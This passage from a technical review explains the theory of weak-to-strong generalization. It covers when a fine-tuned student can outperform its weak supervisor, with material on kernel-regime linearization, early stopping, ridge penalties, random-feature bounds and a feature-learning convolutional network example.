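Rescaling the output makes full fine-tuning behave more like the linear model. If the network outputs $100\,\big(\tfrac12(w\cdot x)^2 - \tfrac12\big)$, then $w_2$ only has to rise to 0.008 to produce the coefficient 0.8, and the expansion is off by a constant of about 0.003. With suitable scaling, width has the same effect in very wide networks, because the change in output is spread over a great many weights and each moves very little.

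Adding a third input $x_3$ shows a limit of the kernel regime. At $w=(1,0,0)$ the tangent features are $1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$. The concept $x_2x_3$ is uncorrelated with all of them, so the linearized student can't approximate it at all. The full unit can represent it after a large change in $w$, since $w=(0,1,1)$ gives $1 + x_2x_3$. But if the labels are $x_2x_3$, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ and $w_3$ is exactly zero at this starting point.

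| Concept | Starting weights | Linear head on the last layer | Linearized fine-tuning | Larger weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | no | yes | yes |
| $x_2x_3$ | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | no | no | yes |

The pre-trained weights, as much as the concept itself, determine whether a concept is decodable from the last layer, present only in the tangent features, or reachable only by larger weight changes. In the three-feature network used earlier to compare the frozen and fine-tuned students, $x_1x_2$ was also present only in the tangent features. The gradient of $|p_1x_1+p_2x_2|$ at $p=(1,0)$ is again $(1, x_1x_2)$. The linearized network could therefore fit $x_1x_2$ whether it was the true concept or the supervisor's error.

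### The misfit inequality and the price of many features

The linearized student can compute the functions $f(x;\theta_0) + v\cdot\varphi(x)$ for every weight change $v$. A weighted average of two such functions is the function given by the same weighted average of their weight changes. The set is therefore convex, so the misfit inequality holds under the same conditions as for a linear head.

The expansion holds only for small weight changes, so it is safer to allow only those $v$ up to some length $r$. This set is still convex, but the true function must now be expressible with a small weight change. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, give some reason to doubt that it is. When they fitted image labels with tangent features, the fitted coefficients kept growing in size with the number of examples, so quickly that they suggest treating the true function as having infinite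 norm. The student could then only approximate the true function, and the guarantee would shrink accordingly.

Small departures from linearity do less damage. If the real student's outputs differ from the linearized student's by at most $\delta$ in root mean square, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{real student's error} \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{\text{linearized student's error}} + \delta\big)^2.$$

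If the linearized error is 0.04, as in the example, and $\delta = 0.05$, the real error is at most 0.0625, still far below the supervisor's 0.29.

The larger problem comes from the number of features. On $n$ training examples, the kernel forms an $n\times n$ matrix. Under gradient descent on the squared loss with very small steps, the part of the training error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ decays like $e^{-\mu t}$, where $t$ is training time in suitable units. If every eigenvalue is positive, all of the training error eventually disappears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the case where some movement of the weights can correct every residual direction on the training set. With billions of weights and some thousands of examples, every eigenvalue should normally be positive unless examples are near-duplicates. The student then eventually reproduces every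 weak label it trained on, so its misfit on those examples and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed kernel matrices on 32 examples for a small language model and found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. With an eigenvalue this small, some patterns in the labels would take extremely long to fit, so it matters when training stops.

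A classical result on linear regression makes the effect of an exact fit explicit. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, study a model with weight vector $\theta_0$ that gradient descent fine-tunes to zero loss on labels from another linear function. If the weak supervisor is that other function, with weights $\theta_w$, the student ends at

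$$P_\perp\,\theta_0 + P_\parallel\,\theta_w,$$

where $P_\parallel$ projects onto the span of the training inputs and $P_\perp$ onto everything orthogonal to it. The student copies the supervisor wherever the training inputs reach and keeps its pre-trained behaviour elsewhere. More weakly labelled data enlarges the span until nothing but the supervisor remains. For a linearized network the same formula holds with tangent features as the inputs. It already fails for deep linear networks, which compute a linear function of the input but depend on products of their weights. Shachaf and colleagues find that depth changes which solution fine-tuning reaches.

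### Which supervisor errors the student's kernel can absorb

A student that fits the weak labels perfectly on the training examples can still differ from its supervisor on new ones. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) work out when this happens. Supervisor and student each have fixed features and fit a linear function to them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. They calculate PredGap, the mean squared difference on new inputs between the predictions of the student trained on weak labels and those of the same student trained on true labels. If the student trained on true labels is nearly perfect, PredGap is approximately the weakly trained student's error.

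Let $\hat y$ be the vector of true labels on the student's $n$ examples. For each model, let $\hat K$ be the kernel matrix of its principal features on these examples. Define

$$P = \tfrac1n \hat K\Big(\tfrac1n\hat K + (\beta+\gamma)I\Big)^{-1},$$

with $\beta$ for the ridge penalty and $\gamma$ for the additional regularization that comes from the remaining features. This matrix multiplies a label pattern along an eigenvector by $\mu/(\mu+\beta+\gamma)$, where $\mu$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $\tfrac1n\hat K$. Patterns with large eigenvalues pass almost unchanged, while those with small ones nearly vanish. The main theorem is

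$$\text{PredGap} = \Big\|\,P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\hat y\,\Big\|^2 \pm o(1),$$

with $w$ for the weak supervisor and $s$ for the strong student. The factor $(I-P_w)\hat y$ is the part of the labels that the supervisor fails to learn, in other words its error. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only the part of that error which the student's principal features can express. A supervisor can be badly wrong without harming the student, as long as its errors look like nothing the student's kernel represents well.

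The theorem needs each model's features to split into a principal part and a remainder:

- On the principal part, the covariance of the features and their correlation with the labels must be nearly the same in the training samples as in the population.
- On the remainder, the kernel matrix must be very small or close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that each example resembles only itself.
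- The remainder must also be almost orthogonal between the supervisor's examples and the student's, and have little variance in the population.
- The ridge penalty must not be too small compared with the remainder's departure from that uniform pattern.

A student can memorize every weak label in the remainder without affecting its answers on other inputs, because each example resembles only itself there. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the truth $y$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and the supervisor sees it mixed with independent noise $\zeta$. With their setting of 0.6 for the signal's share, the weak labels are about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$ and have an error of 0.4. The student has $y$ as its one principal feature, plus a very large number of small noise features. It fits the weak labels almost exactly, yet on new inputs it predicts roughly $0.6y$, with an error of 0.16. The gain of 0.24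 equals the misfit if the misfit is measured on new inputs instead of the training examples. The student improves on its supervisor only because $\zeta$ is not among its principal features. If it were, the student would learn to predict $\zeta$ on new inputs as well.

Xue and colleagues predict the student's error without true labels, using as their score the operator norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$, the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. The squared score times the mean squared label bounds PredGap, up to a vanishing term. They tested the score in three settings, each time holding the student fixed and varying the supervisor. In the first, 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT, a larger pre-trained transformer, on three datasets of molecules' physical properties. In the second, 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger embedding model on two datasets of moral judgements.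 In both of these settings they trained only a linear head, as the theory assumes. In the third, they used full fine-tuning, with 28 small language models supervising Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

In every setting, supervisors with a lower score tended to produce students with a lower error, including under full fine-tuning. For the smaller supervisors, with activation vectors of up to about 8,000 to 10,000 entries, model size predicted the student's error poorly, but the score still predicted it well. The result for full fine-tuning is only moderately strong evidence, because Xue and colleagues tuned the score's settings separately for each dataset, over a grid of 98 combinations, and reported the best one. They also show the rest of the grid, where the rank correlation falls to about 0.6 at worst, which is probably the fairer figure to use.

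The full fine-tuning test has two further limits. First, Xue and colleagues computed the score from the pre-trained model's activations across layers, because last-layer embeddings had worked less well, and left tangent features to future work. The test therefore shows that fixed representations help predict the results of full fine-tuning, which could be true whether or not Qwen-7B stayed in the kernel regime. Second, the score ranks students by error, not by gain, and a student with a good supervisor can have low error without any gain.

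### Does language-model fine-tuning stay in the kernel regime?

The claim that full fine-tuning behaves like a linear model rests largely on two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of adapting pre-trained image networks: full fine-tuning, regression on the tangent features, and regression on the last layer's activations. The test error rates were as follows.

| Network and dataset | Last layer | Tangent features | Full fine-tuning |
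|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

Tangent features close between 66% and 83% of the gap between the last layer and full fine-tuning, so most of what these networks gained from fine-tuning was already linearly available in their gradients. Similar accuracy does not show that fine-tuning itself behaves like a kernel method, but Malladi and colleagues tested this too. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks the kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, and on 8 of these, training also met their criteria for kernel behaviour. With 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent,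 the kernel scored 89.2% on a sentiment task where fine-tuning scored 89.7%. At the other extreme, the kernel scored 77.8% on classifying questions by type, where fine-tuning scored 93.2%.

Their criteria are lenient. A task passes the linearization test if the linearized network achieves at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, a threshold they set by hand. They also found that the kernel solved a news classification task, but training on it with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, did not show kernel behaviour. A small learning rate would probably have preserved kernel behaviour, but a larger one performed best.

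Most of their positive results also depend on a prompt that turns the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a review. With a new classification head instead, the gap between kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. Their theorem explains why, since it assumes that as the network gets wider, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every training example before fine-tuning starts. This means the pre-trained model must already come close to predicting the training labels.

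Weak-to-strong training violates this assumption in two ways. First, the student gets a new linear head in the protocol of Burns and colleagues, which Xue and colleagues followed for Qwen-7B. Second, even with a good prompt, a student that already predicts the right answers has a large loss derivative wherever the supervisor is wrong. The theorem therefore does not apply to the examples that determine whether the student copies its supervisor's errors, though training may still stay close to linear there.

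Later work gives the claim some support. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* proves that the kernel stays stable from a pre-trained start in sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directions remain remarkably stable. That could be enough for the misfit inequality, since rescaling features does not change which functions a linear model can express. The survey-like *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes language-model fine-tuning as near-linearized, but one of the two works it cites for this is the paper by Malladi and colleagues.

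Direct comparisons give less support to the linear approximation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text, with fine-tuning of the linearized model. Ordinary fine-tuning had the highest accuracy throughout, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend also holds for language models, the kernel regime would describe large students better than it describes RoBERTa-base.

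Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to enforce the linear regime instead of assuming it. They add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on movement away from the pre-trained weights and prove that the total movement then stays bounded, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, their bound on movement grows in proportion to training time. Their bound on the distance between the fine-tuned network and its linearization grows with training time with or without the penalty, so it is informative only for short runs.

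They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, training LoRA weights instead of the whole network. On a sentiment task, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut the weight movement from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of its linearization fell only from 0.54 to 0.43. That is still large for a task with two labels. If the unit is nats, the divergence of a fully confident prediction from a 50/50 one is 0.69. On a grammaticality task the divergence was smaller, at 0.21 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 brought the predictions closer still, but accuracy fell to 89.3% on sentiment and from 79.7% to 74.6% on grammaticality. Small weight changes are therefore easy to get, but they aren't enough to make a network of this size behave linearly.

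Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that fine-tuning can go beyond the linearized regime and change the features, so a linear theory may miss part of what happens. They point out that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains from updating the whole model than from training only a head. But they also describe fine-tuning as often falling into a kernel regime, and they analyse a linear model on those grounds.

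The objection is a sound warning, but the evidence they cite does not settle the matter. Wei and colleagues found that a linear model on tangent features performs much better than one on last-layer features. A fully fine-tuned student could therefore have a larger gain than a frozen one while staying in the kernel regime. Telling the two explanations apart would require training a linearized student and an ordinary fine-tuned student on the same weak labels, and the comparisons above all use true labels. It isn't obvious which student would have the larger gain. The linearized one usually learns the task somewhat less well, but it may also learn fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

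## Early stopping and regularization when features stay fixed

The misfit inequality does not guarantee any gain for a student that can fit all its weak labels, but it describes the student at the end of training. Partway through, the student has fitted some patterns in the labels almost completely and others hardly at all, and it can be more accurate than its supervisor.

### Fast and slow patterns

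With unlimited weak labels, the kernel's eigenvectors become eigenfunctions, which are patterns over all inputs, and gradient descent still learns each one at its own exponential rate. Let $w_k$ be the coefficient of the weak labels on pattern $k$, and $\lambda_k$ the pattern's eigenvalue. If the student's output starts at zero, its coefficient at training time $t$ is

$$s_k(t) = \big(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\big)\,w_k .$$

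The student has fitted 95% of the pattern with kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ by about $t = 3/\lambda_k$. For a linear head, the kernel is that of its last-layer features, and for a fully fine-tuned student in the kernel regime, it is the neural tangent kernel.

Suppose the truth is $(1, 0)$, where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a pattern in the supervisor's errors. The weak labels are $(0.9, 0.5)$, so the supervisor's squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$. Let the eigenvalue be 1 for the concept and 0.1 for the error pattern. At $t=3$ the student is at about $(0.86, 0.13)$. It has learned most of the concept and little of the error pattern, so its squared error is only 0.04. By $t=30$ it has reached $(0.90, 0.48)$ and its squared error has risen to 0.24.

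With the eigenvalues swapped, the student is at $(0.23, 0.48)$ at $t=3$. It has learned nearly all of the mistake but only about a quarter of the concept, and its error is 0.81.

| Training time | Student's error, concept learned first | Student's error, mistake learned first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| unlimited | 0.26 | 0.26 |

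In the last column, no stopping time brings the student below 0.26. It does best when trained to the end, where it matches its supervisor.

The weak labels are the same in both columns, and the student's distance from them falls steadily in both. Someone with only weak labels therefore can't tell from the training loss which case they are in or when to stop. They need some true labels, or a reason to believe that the kernel favours the concept. In the kernel regime, the pre-trained weights determine the eigenvalues, so whether the kernel favours the concept is fixed before fine-tuning begins.

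### Random-feature networks

The toy example assumes that the supervisor's error is in a slow pattern. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens without being assumed when the supervisor's only weakness is that it is too small.

The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer, so only the output layer trains. The supervisor has $M$ hidden units, and the student has far more, which the analysis treats as infinitely many. The supervisor trains on unlimited data with true labels until it reaches the lowest error its units allow. The student starts with its output weights at zero, trains on unlimited data labeled by the supervisor, and stops at a chosen time.

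In the version with linear units, the inputs have many coordinates with decreasing variance, and the truth depends only on the first few. The supervisor can use only $M$ random combinations of the coordinates, so its best approximation to the truth puts some weight on every coordinate. Any weight on the low-variance coordinates is error, and the student learns these coordinates slowly. With ReLU units and inputs on a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of the coordinates. These are polynomial patterns sorted by degree, and the student learns the higher degrees more slowly.

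Let $L_w$ and $L_s$ be the errors of the supervisor and the student, and scale the truth to have mean square 1. For ReLU networks with $d$-dimensional inputs, the truth may be any even polynomial of degree at most $k$. If $M$ is at least of order $d^{2k}$ and the student stops at a time of order $\log M$, then with probability at least $1-3/M$

$$L_s \;\le\; C_{d,k}\,\frac{\log^2 M + \log^2 L_w}{\sqrt M}\;L_w .$$

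The ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's thus approaches zero as the supervisor gets wider. But the required width, $d^{2k}$, is large, at about a million units for 32-dimensional inputs and a quadratic target function.

Medvedev and colleagues get a stronger rate by also assuming Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing the kernel's eigenfunctions with Gaussian variables would leave the errors unchanged. Under this assumption, $L_s$ is at most of order $L_w^{1.49}$, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a rate of $L_w^2$ without the assumption for linear units and one choice of variances.

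They also simulated ReLU networks on 32-dimensional inputs, with supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384. The best student error was close to $1.18\,L_w^{1.85}$, and students trained to convergence ended with the supervisor's error. The best error in each case was found by using the ground truth to choose the stopping time, so a user with only weak labels would probably do somewhat worse.

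Their most general theorem allows any positive semidefinite kernel for the student, which includes the tangent kernel of a fine-tuned network. It assumes that the truth lies within the top $K$ eigenfunctions and that the supervisor has reached its minimum. For any $S \ge K$ and stopping time $T$,

$$L_s \;\le\; \Big(1-\big(1-\lambda_{S+1}^2T^2\big)\,\kappa_S\Big)L_w \;+\; \frac{e^{-\lambda_K T}}{2-e^{-\lambda_K T}} .$$

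The number $\kappa_S$ is close to 1 when nearly all of the supervisor's error lies outside the top $S$ eigenfunctions. The first term is the share of the supervisor's error that the student may have picked up by the time it stops, and the last is the error from stopping before it has learned the truth. To make both small, $T$ must be large compared with $1/\lambda_K$ and small compared with $1/\lambda_{S+1}$, which requires a gap between the two eigenvalues. The theorem could apply to full fine-tuning in the kernel regime, but someone would have to show that a real model's tangent kernel has such a gap, with the concept in the eigenfunctions above it and the supervisor's errors in those below.

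Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the improvement. For every stopping time,

$$L_s \;\ge\; \tfrac14\Big(\sqrt{1+3L_w}-\sqrt{1-L_w}\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac34 L_w^2 .$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.009. If the supervisor's error is 0.5, the student's is at least 0.19, and at 0.9, where the supervisor is only slightly better than always answering zero, it is at least 0.65. In a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, the last student's error is still at least $\tfrac14 L_w^2$, however long the chain and even if each student has different features.

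The proof requires that scaling down the supervisor's output by a constant factor would not reduce its error, and that scaling down the student's output would not reduce its error against the weak labels. A supervisor at its minimum error meets this condition, and so does a student trained by gradient flow with a fixed kernel. The supervisor in the toy example does not, because multiplying its output by 0.85 would cut its error from 0.26 to 0.24. Its student can therefore reach an error of 0.04, which is below the limit of about 0.056 for a supervisor with error 0.26. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether networks that change their features have a similar limit.

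The gap between the exponents 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks now seems closed. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error is of order $L_w^2$ when the truth is a single spherical harmonic and the supervisor has enough units to learn it. Their result for the actual networks also depends on Gaussian universality, which they support with simulations.

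The student's error can be split into a part that falls during training, as the student learns the truth, and a part that rises as it fits the supervisor's random errors. A supervisor with $d^\alpha$ units makes most of these errors near degree $\alpha$, the limit of what it can represent. If the truth has a degree lower than $\alpha$, the student can stop at any point after learning the truth and before fitting these errors, and it will improve on its supervisor by some power of $d$.

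Two of their examples show what goes wrong when part of the target function is slow to learn. In the first, the target is mostly of degree two, with a share of order $1/d$ in degree four, and the supervisor has $d^3$ units, too few to represent degree four. The supervisor's error and the best student's error are both of order $1/d$, because early stopping can remove errors the supervisor added but can't recover the degree-four part it missed. In the second, the supervisor has $d^5$ units and can learn both degrees, and the degree-four share is only of order $d^{-5}$. By the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also learned the supervisor's errors in that degree, so its best error is of order $L_w^{5/3}$ instead of $L_w^2$.

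### Penalties on the weights

A ridge penalty $r$ multiplies pattern $k$ by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+r)$, which separates fast patterns from slow ones less sharply than early stopping does. In the first toy case, the best penalty (about 0.155) gives an error of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the best stopping time.

Moniri and Hassani study ridge regression when every input direction has the same variance, so that no direction is faster than another. The truth is a linear function $\beta_*\cdot x$ of $d$ Gaussian inputs, with $\beta_*$ pointing in a random direction. The supervisor trains on $n_w$ examples whose labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with penalty $r_w$. It then labels $n_s$ fresh inputs, on which the student trains with penalty $r_s$. All three of $d$, $n_w$ and $n_s$ grow in proportion. The best penalty for the supervisor is known to be $\sigma^2 d/n_w$, and the outcome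 depends on which side of it $r_w$ lies:

- If $r_w$ is at or above the optimum, the student's error is never lower than the supervisor's, whatever its penalty.
- If $r_w$ is below the optimum and the student has more weak labels than weights, it wins with any positive penalty up to some threshold.
- If $r_w$ is below the optimum but the student is over-parameterized, with fewer weak labels than weights, it wins only when $r_w$ is far enough below and $r_s$ lies in a bounded range.

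Their formula for the errors explains the pattern. Let $\beta_w$ be the supervisor's weights. After some rearrangement,

$$L_s - L_w = -\,\big(2r_s m_1 - r_s^2 m_2\big)\big(\|\beta_w\|^2-\beta_w\cdot\beta_*\big) + r_s^2 m_2\;\beta_w\cdot\beta_*,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend only on $r_s$ and $d/n_s$, and the first bracket is positive. The last term is a cost that the student always pays. It can win only if $\|\beta_w\|^2$ exceeds $\beta_w\cdot\beta_*$, which means that the supervisor's weights are too large and scaling them down would help. At the optimal penalty the two are equal. Since all directions look alike, shrinking is the only correction a ridge student can make. When $r_s$ is small the cost almost vanishes for a student with plenty of weak labels, but not for an over-parameterized one.

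(The paper prints the condition for the over-parameterized case with signs under which the student would win when $r_w$ is close to the optimum. That contradicts the error formula, where the first term vanishes there and the cost does not.)

With 500 inputs, 2,000 examples for each model and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best penalty for the supervisor is 0.25. Without a penalty, the supervisor's error against the true function is 0.333. The best ridge student reduces this to 0.263, but the supervisor could have reached 0.236 with the best penalty. A student with fewer than 500 weak labels could not outperform the supervisor in this setting.

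A student can't beat a well-tuned supervisor in this setting. When the truth has a random direction and the noise is Gaussian, ridge regression with the optimal penalty is the best possible predictor on average given the supervisor's data. A student that learns only from the supervisor's labels has no further information about the truth.

In Moniri and Hassani's second result, the student has such information. They replace its penalty with $r_s\|\Gamma^{-1}\beta\|^2$, where $\Gamma = I + d\,vv^\top$. This penalty nearly disappears along $v$ but still applies in every other direction. Training with it is equivalent to training a linear head on frozen features $\Gamma x$, in which pre-training has amplified the direction $v$. If $\zeta$ is the correlation between $v$ and the true direction $\beta_*$, the new student's error is lower than the ordinary ridge student's by $\zeta^2$ times a nonnegative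 quantity.

The student can now beat a supervisor whose penalty is optimal or even too large. In the example above, when the supervisor is at its lowest error of 0.236, the formula gives a lowest student error of about 0.22 for $\zeta = 0.68$ and 0.09 for $\zeta = 0.98$. The features are frozen in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how well pre-training singled out the right direction.

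Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find a similar result for how fast errors fall with more data. If the supervisor has the best width and penalty, no student's error falls faster than the supervisor's. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, so that noise dominates its error, a suitable student always improves the rate, and can sometimes reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. The first finding is compatible with the result of Medvedev and colleagues, whose optimally trained supervisor has unlimited data but too few units, because here the optimum includes the choice of width.

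A shortage of weak labels can have the same effect as a penalty. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the student and supervisor the same features and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. The student fits $m$ weak labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, which confines it to an $m$-dimensional space that may preserve more of the true signal than of the supervisor's noise. The student outperforms its supervisor when $m$ is in an intermediate range. With fewer labels it learns too little of the signal, and with more it also learns the noise. Early stopping is therefore not strictly necessary, but something must prevent the student from reproducing its supervisor completely.

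### Random noise and systematic errors

There are stronger guarantees for labels with random mistakes. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, train every weight of a network with the same penalty on distance from the starting weights that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues later used, written here as $\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. For very wide networks they prove that this is the same as ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel. Let $y$ be the vector of the $n$ true labels, $K$ the kernel matrix on the training inputs and $\sigma$ the scale of the noise. The expected loss on clean data, for a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, is then at most

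$$\frac{\lambda+O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\right) \;+\; \text{terms that vanish as } n \text{ grows}.$$

If $\lambda$ grows slowly with $n$, the noise term goes to zero. The first term also goes to zero if the kernel can fit the true labels with small weights. This guarantee therefore holds for full fine-tuning in the kernel regime, however noisy the labels are.

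However, the theorem requires the noise to be independent across examples and to average zero for every input, which weak labels generally don't satisfy. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question has no random noise, and its labels are exactly $w(x)$. The theorem then applies only with $w$ in place of the truth, so it guarantees that the student comes close to its supervisor.

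Another difference is that more data reduces the error from random label noise but not the error from a systematic pattern. Suppose random noise adds an error of mean square 0.25 to each label. When a student estimates the coefficient of one pattern from 1,000 labels, the noise contributes $0.25/1000 = 0.00025$ to its squared error. If the same 0.25 comes from a systematic pattern, as in the toy example, a student that fits this pattern has the full 0.25 in its error no matter how many labels it trains on.

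Hu and colleagues extend the guarantee to classification with random label flips. The flips may confuse some classes more often than others, as long as the correct class remains the most likely label. This covers a supervisor that mislabels a random 30% of cats as dogs, but not one that labels every cat in the snow a dog. Early stopping or a penalty may still help in the second case, but only if the student's kernel learns "cat" faster than "snow".

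Hu and colleagues also tested a second method, which adds a separate trainable number to the network's output for each training example. The number can fit the noise in that example's label, and it is discarded after training. In the kernel regime, this method is equivalent to the distance penalty. They trained ResNet-34, an image network, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 after changing 60% of the labels to a random other class. The network reached 78.7% accuracy on clean test images with squared loss and early stopping, and 83.9% with the extra numbers and no early stopping. They think this network had probably left the kernel regime, in which case their theorem doesn't explain why the method worked.

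## A network that learns a nonlinear concept from weak labels

The analyses of training described so far keep the student's features fixed or nearly fixed. Oh and colleagues prove a gain for a student whose features change. Their student is a small neural network that starts from random weights. It trains on a linear supervisor's labels and learns a concept that no linear function of the input can compute. The proof covers one artificial family of datasets, built so that the supervisor has a known blind spot.

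### The task and the two networks

Each input consists of three patches in random order, and each patch is a vector with $d$ entries. Two of the patches contain signals that depend on the label $y=\pm1$. The third contains only Gaussian noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ per entry. There are two kinds of signal:

- The easy signal is a vector $\mu_1$ for label $+1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ for label $-1$.
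- The hard signal is a vector $\nu_1$ or $\nu_{-1}$, but with a random sign. An input with label $+1$ may therefore contain $\nu_1$ or $-\nu_1$.

The four signal vectors are orthogonal to each other and to the noise. Oh and colleagues compare the inputs to pictures of dogs. A face is easy to learn from. A tail is harder because it takes up little space or appears in few pictures, and the grass in the background is irrelevant.

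| Kind of input | Share of the data | Signal patches | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | $p_e$ | $\mu_y$ and $\mu_y$ | almost always correct |
| Both-signal | $p_b$ | $\mu_y$ and $\pm\nu_y$ | almost always correct |
| Hard-only | $p_h$ | $\pm\nu_y$ and $\pm\nu_y$ | correct half the time |

The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weight vector $w$ to every patch and adds up the results:

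$$w\cdot x^{(1)} + w\cdot x^{(2)} + w\cdot x^{(3)}.$$

The weak label is the sign of this sum. For every choice of $w$, the supervisor's error on hard-only inputs is exactly one half. Reversing the sign of all three patches in such an input gives an equally likely input with the same true label, because the hard signal's sign carries no information about the label. The reversal also changes the sign of the supervisor's output, so the supervisor classifies exactly one of the two inputs correctly. Its overall error is therefore at least $p_h/2$.

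The student has $m$ positive filters $u_r$ and $m$ negative filters $v_r$, each followed by a ReLU:

$$f(X) = \frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{p=1}^3 \max\big(0,\,u_r\cdot x^{(p)}\big) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{p=1}^3 \max\big(0,\,v_r\cdot x^{(p)}\big).$$

Training changes only the filters, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at $1/m$ and $-1/m$. This is the reverse of linear probing, which trains the last layer on fixed features.

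Two filters per label are enough to classify every example. The positive filters can be $\mu_1+\nu_1$ and $\mu_1-\nu_1$. On a patch $\nu_1$, the first outputs $\|\nu\|^2$ and the second outputs 0, and on $-\nu_1$ the outputs are swapped. Their sum is $\|\nu\|^2$ in both cases, so the sign of the patch doesn't affect it. On $\mu_1$, both filters output $\|\mu\|^2$. The negative filters, built in the same way from $\mu_{-1}$ and $\nu_{-1}$, output 0 on all of these patches, and no filter responds to the noise.

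### How the hard signal gets correct labels

The supervisor trains on true labels by gradient descent with the logistic loss. Examples that contain $\nu_1$ push $w$ towards $\nu_1$ and examples that contain $-\nu_1$ push it away, so their effects nearly cancel. The easy signals always push $w$ in the same direction, so their effects accumulate. Oh and colleagues prove that the trained supervisor makes almost no errors on inputs with an easy signal. Its overall error is about $p_h/2$, which is close to the lowest possible for a supervisor of this form.

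The student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both signals. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy patch, so the student trains on the hard patch with a correct label.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, of which 400 are easy-only, 300 both-signal and 300 hard-only. The supervisor mislabels about 150 of the hard-only inputs. The both-signal inputs contain 300 hard patches, all with correct labels. Each hard-only input contains two hard patches, so together they contribute about 300 with correct labels and about 300 with wrong ones. These cancel, leaving the 300 correctly labelled hard patches from the both-signal inputs.

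The ReLU then keeps the two signs apart. A filter with $u\cdot\nu_1>0$ has a nonzero gradient on patches equal to $\nu_1$ but a zero gradient on patches equal to $-\nu_1$, where its output is zero. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on $n$ weak labels changes its response to the hard signal by

$$\frac{\eta}{mn}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} g_i - \sum_{\text{wrong}} g_i\Big)\|\nu\|^2.$$

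The sums run over the patches equal to $\nu_1$, grouped by whether the weak label is correct. The number $g_i$ is the size of the loss derivative on example $i$. It is close to 0 when the student fits the weak label well and close to 1 when the student confidently disagrees with it.

As long as the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, $u\cdot\nu_1$ grows. If a filter starts with $u\cdot\nu_1<0$, the patches equal to $-\nu_1$ give it the opposite update, and $u\cdot\nu_1$ becomes more negative. Since the filters are initialized randomly, about half of the positive filters come to detect $\nu_1$ and the others $-\nu_1$. Similarly, about half of the negative filters come to detect $\nu_{-1}$ and the others $-\nu_{-1}$.

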